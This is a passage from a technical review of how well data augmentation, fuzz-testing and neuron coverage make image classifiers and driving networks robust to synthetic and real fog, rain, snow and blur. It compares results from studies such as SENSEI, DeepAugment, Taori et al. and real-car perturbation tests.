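The measure uses the distance to the closest augmentation because a method such as AugMix produces a wide range of images, and a few that resemble the corruption may be enough for the network to learn from. Suppose a corruption's mean position is (4, 3), and an augmentation method produces transformations at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 2). The minimum distance is 1. The distance from the corruption to the average of the three augmentations is about 3.1, which would make the method look far less relevant.

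For most corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error rate after training. To test larger distances, Mintun and colleagues built a benchmark of ten corruptions that leave images recognizable to people but lie far from those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles and checkerboard cut-outs. Several augmentation methods that did well on ImageNet-C improved accuracy less on the new benchmark, so they are less general than their ImageNet-C results suggested.

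The distance depends on the network that supplies the coordinates, so a small value doesn't guarantee a gain. It is most useful as a warning that the classifier has already trained on an effect close to one in the test, such as fog. For traffic signs, a developer could train with one fog program and test with another, or leave fog out of training to learn whether the other effects help with fog. Photographs of real fog provide a stricter test, and researchers have used them to evaluate later methods such as DeepAugment.

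### Training on the hardest version of each image

Random augmentation often produces versions of an image that the network already classifies correctly. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes SENSEI, a tool that uses a genetic search to find harder versions during training. It represents each version as a list of settings, such as "rotate by 1 degree, move by 2 pixels, shear by −0.15". In every epoch, it creates new lists by changing one setting or by joining the beginning of one list to the end of another. The network then trains on the version with the highest loss, and the search continues from the best lists in the next epoch.

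SENSEI applies every list of settings to the original photograph, so changes can't accumulate as they do in DeepTest. Each setting has a limit, such as 30 degrees for rotation. The transformed photograph replaces the original for that epoch, so the training set stays the same size.

Gao and colleagues tested 15 classifiers of traffic signs, clothing, small photographs, faces and house numbers. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images for which the network classifies every tested version correctly. This is very strict. If errors were independent, a network with a 95% chance of classifying each version correctly would pass on only about 36% of images with 20 versions each. The table gives average robust accuracy for rotation, translation and shear, and for these three plus zoom, brightness and contrast. The second column excludes the face classifiers.

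| Training images | Three transformations | Six transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| One random version | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Hardest of ten random versions | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Genetic search | 79.9% | 66.0% |

Training on one random version of each image per epoch provides most of the gain. Choosing the hardest of ten random versions, a method by Engstrom and colleagues, adds another 10 to 16 percentage points, and the genetic search adds about 5 to 7 more. However, the test uses the same six transformations as training, so it doesn't measure robustness to others, such as fog, rain or blur.

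Gao and colleagues also compared SENSEI with the procedure most testing tools use, which is to train a network, find images it gets wrong and then retrain it. Retraining gave a robust accuracy of 78% on traffic signs and 44% on small photographs, compared with 88% and 71% for SENSEI. They allowed both methods the same number of candidate versions, but the retrained networks learned from the altered images for only five epochs. Brief retraining was therefore less effective than augmentation throughout training, though longer retraining might have done better.

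### Does coverage help to choose the training images?

A fair test would take two sets of images of equal size from the same pool, one selected by coverage and one at random, and train the same network on each. It would then measure accuracy on new photographs and repeat the training several times, because even two runs on identical data differ slightly. The closest result so far comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that fuzzed images that raised coverage were no better for retraining than those that didn't.

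SENSEI's result is more favourable. Gao and colleagues changed the genetic search to raise neuron coverage instead of the loss. The table shows robust accuracy for rotation, translation and shear, averaged over each dataset's classifiers.

| Choice of training version | Traffic signs | Clothing | Small photographs | Faces | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.3% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 65.6% |
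| Highest loss of ten random versions | 84.0% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Genetic search by coverage | 85.2% | 79.3% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 80.4% |
| Genetic search by loss | 88.2% | 79.7% | 70.7% | 81.8% | 80.2% |

Coverage beats random selection by almost 10 points on faces and by 10 to 16 points on the other datasets. This supports coverage more strongly than the retraining experiments in DeepTest or DeepXplore do. One explanation is that rotation and shear raise coverage most, as DeepTest's measurements on steering networks suggest, so a search for coverage ends up choosing large rotations and shears. A classifier is also most likely to fail on these images. If this explanation is right, a rule that simply prefers strong settings might work equally well without using neuron outputs. The experiment includes neither this rule nor a genetic search with random selection.

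A developer also has little reason to choose coverage over the loss. The loss did better on four of the five datasets, and the difference on the fifth was only 0.2 points. Using coverage made training take 50% longer.

In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) ran the comparison on a detector. They used 15,000 pictures of crowds, 10,000 for the original training and 5,000 for finding errors. The program altered the colours, brightness, contrast and sharpness of pictures from the second group, flipped them, shifted them slightly and cropped them. An altered picture counted as an error if the detector's average precision dropped to 60% or less of its value on the original, or 30% or less in a stricter version. The researchers added the errors to the training data and retrained the detector, with or without also requiring that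 the altered picture raise coverage.

The detector originally scored 43.5 on clean pictures and 25.3 under the detection benchmark's 15 corruptions. The table shows the average relative improvement after retraining on these errors.

| Test pictures | Coverage required | Coverage ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |

Requiring coverage didn't help. Scores on corrupted pictures were similar, at about 34.6 with the requirement and 35.3 without it. Changing the error limit from 60% to 30% had a larger effect, lowering the improvement without the requirement from 41.1% to 37.6%. With coverage required, the improvement was smallest for plain neuron coverage, at 32 to 33%.

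The comparison isn't quite fair to coverage. When the search used coverage, an image had to meet an extra condition to count, so it probably added fewer pictures to the training set. The paper doesn't report how many were added in each case. The general improvement is also hard to attribute to the transformations, because the program added the original of each failing picture as well. The retrained detectors learned from these new scenes, which may explain much of the 26% gain on clean pictures. Retraining on the unaltered pictures alone would have been a useful control.

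In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared seven coverage criteria, including neuron coverage, three kinds of surprise coverage and a measure of how far images lie from the centre of their class in the network's last layer. They fuzzed four classifiers with effects such as fog, rain, motion blur and changes in brightness. They then retrained each classifier on the failures found with one criterion and tested it on failures found with the others.

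Average accuracy on these test images rose from 3% to 80%, and from 1% to 78% for traffic signs. The starting values were low because the fuzzer had kept only images that the original classifier got wrong. The choice of criterion made little difference. All 84 fuzzing setups used some form of coverage, so the study can't show whether the same fuzzer would have done as well without it.

How the fuzzer chose its seeds mattered much more. Under TensorFuzz's rule, which favours recently altered images, only about 7% of the seeds led to a failure. Vekariya and colleagues raised this share to 78% by limiting how often the fuzzer may alter copies of one seed. On a set of small photographs with 100 classes, retraining on the more varied images raised accuracy on the fuzzed test images by 84 percentage points, 60 points more than retraining on images produced with TensorFuzz's rule.

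They attribute the gain to more diverse training images, but the retrained network may instead be partly recognising the photographs used in the test. All the seed photographs came from the classifiers' test sets, and the fuzzed images for training and testing came from the same pool of seeds. When the fuzzer uses more seeds, more of the photographs behind the final test also appear in training, altered in a different way. Splitting the seeds into separate training and test groups before fuzzing would have ruled this out.

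*RobOT* (2021) selects and generates training images by how much they should improve a network's robustness. On four datasets, it improved robustness against adversarial examples by an average of 50.65% more than DeepGini, a method that selects images by the network's uncertainty. This figure is relative, so if DeepGini improved a network by 20 percentage points, an advantage of that size would mean about 30. DeepGini measures uncertainty as 1 − Σ p², where p are the classifier's output probabilities. This gives 0.18 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. The experiment supports choosing training images for a specific purpose, but it doesn't show whether neuron coverage is useful for weather images, because it tested adversarial examples and compared RobOT with an uncertainty-based method.

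### What augmentation costs

The effect on clean accuracy varies. SENSEI increased it on four of the five datasets but reduced it on clothing:

| | Traffic signs | Clothing | Small photographs | Faces | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.7% | 92.8% | 88.0% | 85.4% | 93.4% |
| SENSEI | 97.4% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 94.6% |

Higher clean accuracy doesn't show that a classifier is robust either. Gao and colleagues also tried mixup, which trains on blends of two photographs and their labels. Mixup gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training on all five datasets, but its robust accuracy on traffic signs was only 1.7%.

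Vekariya and colleagues report hardly any loss of clean accuracy on average, although it fell by 2 to 3 points on traffic signs and rose by more than 3 points on the photographs with 100 classes. But they measured clean accuracy on the same test photographs they had used as seeds. A network that has trained on a foggy copy of a photograph has an advantage on the clear original, so the true loss is probably larger than reported.

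Searching for hard images takes time because the network has to evaluate each candidate. In tests on three classifiers, SENSEI took 5.6 to 6 times as long as ordinary training. A faster version skips an image for as long as the network handles it well. This reduced training time by 25% on average but lowered robust accuracy by about 0.5 to 2 points. On face images it saved almost no time, because few were easy enough to skip. AugMix needs no search, but the network has to process the original and both mixtures at each step.

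Measuring coverage adds to the computing time if the program has to track individual neurons. In the fuzzing runs by Vekariya and colleagues, the fastest criterion took about two hours per dataset. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long on average, and k-multisection coverage needed six and a half days on the photographs with 100 classes. *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, an industrial case study in which augmentation by genetic search beat two random methods, drew on interviews with developers and concluded that augmentation must not slow training down.

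### Large pretrained networks

The billions of web pictures used to train some networks already include plenty of fog, blur and compression, so adding more may help these networks less than it helped ResNet-50. Training on an unfamiliar effect can still help them a great deal, as LAION-C's vertical lines did for one large network. As with DeepTest's fog, that network was tested on the same effect it had trained on, though on different photographs.

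None of the comparisons of coverage with other ways of choosing training images used a network this large. The largest classifier in the 2026 fuzzing study was VGG-16, an architecture from 2014. Tracking every neuron would take even longer in a large network, whereas training already computes the loss.

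## Do results on synthetic weather carry over to real conditions?

Developers who test or train classifiers with artificial fog want them to work in real fog. A classifier's score on synthetic images may predict its score on real ones, and training on synthetic images may raise the real score, but either can be true without the other. Suppose classifier A recognises 80% of signs in artificial fog and 60% in real fog, while classifier B recognises 70% and 50%. The synthetic test correctly ranks A above B. If training B on artificial fog then raises its score there to 90% but leaves its score in real fog at 50%, the synthetic test will wrongly rank B above A.

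### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

The best-known sceptical result comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), who tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a distribution shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, and natural if the test set contains only unmodified photographs.

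Like the mean corruption error, raw accuracy on shifted images also rewards a network for being better in general. In one of their examples, a network falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy on the shifted images but loses 14 points instead of 5. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fit a curve to 78 standard networks, which shows the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of clean accuracy. Then

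effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted images − accuracy expected from the clean accuracy.

Suppose the curve gives 68% for a clean accuracy of 80%, and 80% for a clean accuracy of 90%. The first network then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = +7 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A method can have high effective robustness and still make a network less accurate under real conditions. Networks trained against adversarial examples did better on difficult video frames than expected from their clean accuracy, by 6.7 points on average. But this training had lowered their clean accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes.

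One study tested whether synthetic tests predict natural robustness by comparing effective robustness on image corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C, with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test set. The correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The correlation between effective robustness to adversarial attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

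ImageNetV2 was not designed to include fog or blur, so there is no obvious reason why a network that copes with them should do better on it. There was also little variation in effective robustness to predict, since the highest value among the more accurate networks was about 2 points on ImageNetV2 and similar sets. None of the seven natural shifts in the study is a change of weather.

Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted accuracy on the new photographs better than others. But networks trained with brightness changes or Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs. A synthetic test can therefore help predict accuracy under a real shift even if training on the same effect doesn't help.

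### DeepAugment and real blur

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic blur with real blur and reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for the class names together with the word "blurry".

"The Many Faces of Robustness" also introduced DeepAugment, a data augmentation method. It passes each training image through a network built to compress images or increase their resolution, and damages the network as it does so. For example, it may set some weights to zero, reverse their signs or apply an extra convolution between two layers. The output is distorted but usually still recognisable. Using two such networks gives two distorted copies of the training set, and the classifier trains on these together with the originals. DeepAugment doesn't use the corruptions in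 ImageNet-C.

The table gives error rates for ResNet-50. The blur column averages ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur.

| Training | Clean images | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

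Combining DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on real blurry photographs by 7 points. Better overall accuracy can't explain this, because the error on clean images rose slightly. With 1,000 photographs, each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 3 points. The difference between AugMix alone and DeepAugment alone is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the 7-point reduction is probably real.

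The gain on synthetic blur was 20 points, almost three times the gain on real photographs. A developer who saw only the synthetic result would correctly expect an improvement but greatly overestimate its size. Part of the difference may be that pictures people call blurry on Flickr may also be dark or badly framed, and blur kernels don't add those problems.

The same methods helped little when the location changed. A ResNet-50 trained to classify shop fronts in pictures from North America had an error rate of 27.2% on new pictures from there and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the error rate on the French pictures to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.

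### How far do the two studies conflict?

Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as evidence against the sceptics, but most of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of shift. Taori and colleagues showed that a model's average score over many corruptions is a poor predictor of its performance on newly collected ordinary photographs. The blur experiment tested a narrower link and found that results on four synthetic blurs are a good guide to results on real blur. Taori and colleagues expressly allow that a specific synthetic shift might predict a specific natural one.

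Their results even agree on one natural shift, ImageNet-R, another test set from *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It consists of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error there from 63.9% to 53.2%, and Taori and colleagues calculate an effective robustness of 11.2 points for this combination.

Researchers still disagree about how far results on synthetic corruptions generalise to real conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C a systematic proxy for real-world robustness. Their blurry photographs support that claim for 4 of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. They collected no photographs of fog, snow or sensor noise, and blurs are among the easiest corruptions to imitate.

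### Classifiers and photographs of real weather

Few studies test classifiers on real weather. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and motorbikes. Each photograph differs from the training images in one respect: shape, pose, texture, surroundings or weather. Three people removed training images that were too similar to the test images. ResNet-50 classified 85.2% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy fell by 16.0 percentage points in unusual weather, the largest drop of the five, but by only 6.5 points in unusual surroundings.

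Zhao and colleagues conclude that strong data augmentation has only marginal effects on such images and sometimes does harm. Their conclusion covers all five changes and three different tasks, so augmentation could still usefully improve classification in bad weather. But the finding counts against assuming that a method that works on ImageNet-C will work in snow. The extended version of the dataset, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), has 7,983 newly collected photographs, up from 2,632.

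*CNS-Bench* (2025) compares these photographs with generated images of the same kinds of weather. Accuracy fell gradually as the generated weather got stronger, but it stayed above the accuracy on the real photographs. The generated images may be too easy. *CNS-Bench* instead explains that the real photographs also differ in image quality, size and noise, so part of the loss has nothing to do with weather. Either way, accuracy on generated snow is not an estimate of accuracy in real snow. It is probably too high, because poor light and a wet lens also degrade images taken in a snowstorm.

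### Does artificial weather rank networks correctly?

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) directly compares synthetic and real corruptions for segmentation. It tests many networks trained on the Cityscapes street scenes, both on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3 and on *ACDC*, a set of street scenes recorded in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows how strongly the two sets of scores correlate.

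| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

ImageNet-C's fog predicted performance in real fog poorly. The correlation of 0.349 accounts for only 12% of the variation, and the frost corruption, which lays a photograph of frost over the picture, was a much better predictor. One plausible reason is that ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance. Testing fog from the scattering model would show whether this is the cause, but Agnihotri and colleagues didn't do so. The result for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

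Agnihotri and colleagues overstate the result in the first row when they conclude that researchers don't need to go out and photograph bad weather. The correlations are between raw scores, so they have the problem that effective robustness was designed to solve. A network that segments clear streets well will tend to score well in both artificial and real snow, even if it is no more robust than the others. For classifiers, clean accuracy alone predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report the equivalent check, which is how well the networks' scores on clear Cityscapes images predict their scores on ACDC. If that correlation is also around 0.76, the corruptions add nothing to the prediction.

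*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) uses a larger benchmark and again finds a strong correlation. It uses the same corruptions and the same real images, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

Testers can narrow the gap between synthetic and real weather by first measuring photographs of real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, compares real photographs of rain and snow with clear ones. For each kind of weather, it selects two measurements of appearance that distinguish those photographs from the clear ones. Synthetic images at every severity must then fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on these measurements. This rules out unrealistic severities, but a network may still react differently to real and synthetic weather, because images can match on both measurements and differ in other ways.

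Such a check would be most useful for fog. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that severity means different things in a corruption benchmark and in a physical model of fog.

### Training on artificial fog and rain

The evidence that training on synthetic weather helps is older and more consistent, though it too concerns segmentation and detection. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* paired its foggy Cityscapes scenes with a benchmark of real foggy roads, an approach that later work followed. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* used 25,000 scenes in which both the streets and the fog were computer-generated. Networks trained with these scenes did better than earlier methods on real fog around Zurich, and adding the foggy Cityscapes data improved results further. This suggests that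 networks learn partly different things from realistic fog on artificial streets and less exact fog on real streets.

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* reports that further training on rendered rain improved detection by 15% and segmentation by 35% on real rainy scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. These gains are relative, so a detection score of 20 would rise to 23.

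Real pictures of bad weather are still valuable. On *ACDC*, the best network trained on labelled data scored 75.0%, compared with 80.4% for the same network on Cityscapes. Training on ACDC and clear scenes together improved results in both clear and bad weather, while most methods for adapting a clear-weather network to bad weather without labels gained little. These results don't show how many artificial foggy images are worth one labelled photograph of real fog, which a developer with a limited budget would want to know.

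### From single images to a moving car

Tests on recorded images, even real ones, can't show whether a wrong output leads to an accident, because a network's mistake has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test the network steers, so each mistake changes the next image. Suppose a steering network errs by 1 degree to the left in every frame. Its mean squared error is only 1, but the car slowly drifts off the road. If another network errs by 5 degrees, alternately left and right, the errors largely cancel and the car only wobbles, even though the mean squared error is 25.

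In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco applied 32 kinds of image change to a segmentation network and to DAVE-2 steering networks in two driving simulators. In the simulators, they tested each change in 50 runs, on ten roads at five strengths. On unchanged images, the segmentation score was 0.66 and every run succeeded.

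| Change | Segmentation score | Successful runs, Udacity simulator | Successful runs, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Snow hardly affected segmentation but was among the worst changes for driving in one simulator. These results come from two different networks, so we can't infer from them how one network's errors on single images relate to its driving. The difference between the last two columns is more troubling because both used the same type of steering network, trained separately for each simulator. The same snow filter caused 35 failures in one simulator and 2 in the other, so a closed-loop result may not even carry over from one simulator to another.

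The researchers also retrained the steering network on altered images and tested it in the Udacity simulator's own weather. Its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain. The retraining also included new roads, which raised the success rate in clear weather from 64% to 78%, so not all of the gain in fog and rain comes from the altered images. The failure counts imply about 14 runs per condition, so the fog result is a change from 2 successes to 8.

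In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live camera images of a real car, a Volkswagen Passat, while a DAVE-2-style network steered it at 20 km/h along a narrow street with parked cars. They had first applied the same changes to a recording of the route and measured how much the network's steering differed from its output on the unaltered frames.

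The rank correlation between this offline error and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.64. Offline tests are therefore informative, but they missed important cases:

- Synthetic raindrops caused a large offline error of 0.80, yet the car completed the route at the highest strength.
- Frosted-glass blur caused an error of only 0.23, but the car oversteered at the three highest strengths.
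- A filter that keeps only fine detail caused an error of 0.10, and at full strength the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route.

None of the five worst settings offline was among the five worst on the road. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers made only 119 runs across all camera and laser-scanner tests. Most settings apparently had a single run, and many of those tie for worst with a failure rate of 100%.

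The experiment does not show whether results on synthetic fog or rain carry over to real conditions, because the program could not add either effect fast enough to keep up with the camera. Adding fog took 288 milliseconds per image on average, and the camera delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds.

The same study provides the strongest evidence that training on synthetic effects helps in real conditions. The researchers added one randomly altered copy of each training image and retrained the steering network. They then ran driving tests on the original and retrained networks under physical disturbances, three times each.

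| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The difference between one success in 12 and 12 in 12 is far larger than chance would produce, even though many of the synthetic effects were crude. But the training drives in autumn and the test drives in winter used the same 450-metre street. The altered images may have taught the network to rely on features of that street that remain visible through mud and glare. A test on an unfamiliar street would show whether it has learned anything more general. The training also mixed about 40 effects, including artificial raindrops and glare, so it isn't clear which ones helped.

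A classifier usually has no such feedback, but a traffic-sign classifier on a car does get many frames of the same sign. If it misreads a foggy sign at 80 m and reads it correctly at 40 m, the car may have time to react, which an error rate on single photographs doesn't take into account.

### Networks trained on web-scale data

It is hard to say which conditions are unfamiliar to a network trained on a large part of the web. Taori and colleagues found that training on more data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts, but the gains were small and irregular. In the best case on ImageNetV2, the loss of accuracy fell from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images gained 1.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on the same images lost 0.2.

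On ImageNet-R, pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures lowered a large network's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because Instagram is full of drawings and paintings, which ImageNet's collectors had left out. Without examining the training pictures, nobody can tell whether the network generalised or had learned from the same kind of image.

The same doubt applies to fog. On ImageNet-C's fog images, the Instagram network had a corruption error of 42% relative to AlexNet. The same architecture had an error of 60% without the Instagram pictures and 47% with DeepAugment and AugMix. On Gaussian noise, augmentation did better than the Instagram pictures, with an error of 36% compared with 49%. This may be because people post many pictures of misty landscapes and few with pure Gaussian noise, but the experiment doesn't test that.

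*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares networks trained on real photographs with networks trained on generated images. SynCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on generated images. The snow in the table comes from ImageNet-C, and the fog takes distance into account.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 44.3% | 58.8% |
| CLIP | 68.3% | 38.2% | 51.2% |
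| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| SynCLIP | 55.1% | 16.6% | 30.9% |

CLIP kept 56% of its clean accuracy in snow, while SynCLIP kept only 30%. The paper attributes this gap to the noise, blur and bad weather in collections of real photographs, which generated pictures lack. This fits the suspicion raised in LAION-C that networks do well on ImageNet-C because they have trained on similar damage. But a large training set doesn't guarantee robustness. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of pictures, yet the share of accuracy it kept in snow was barely higher than ResNet-50's 55% and well below DINOv2's 80%.

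If a network's training images from the web include real fog, it may do well in artificial and real fog for the same reason, and its synthetic score could then be a better predictor than it was for networks trained only on ImageNet. None of the studies above tested this with classifiers and real weather. The existing test photographs are of limited use because OOD-CV's newly collected images came from internet searches and the blurry photographs came from Flickr, so training data from the web may already include them. A clean test needs photographs taken after the network's training data was collected, ideally of the same signs in clear weather and in fog.
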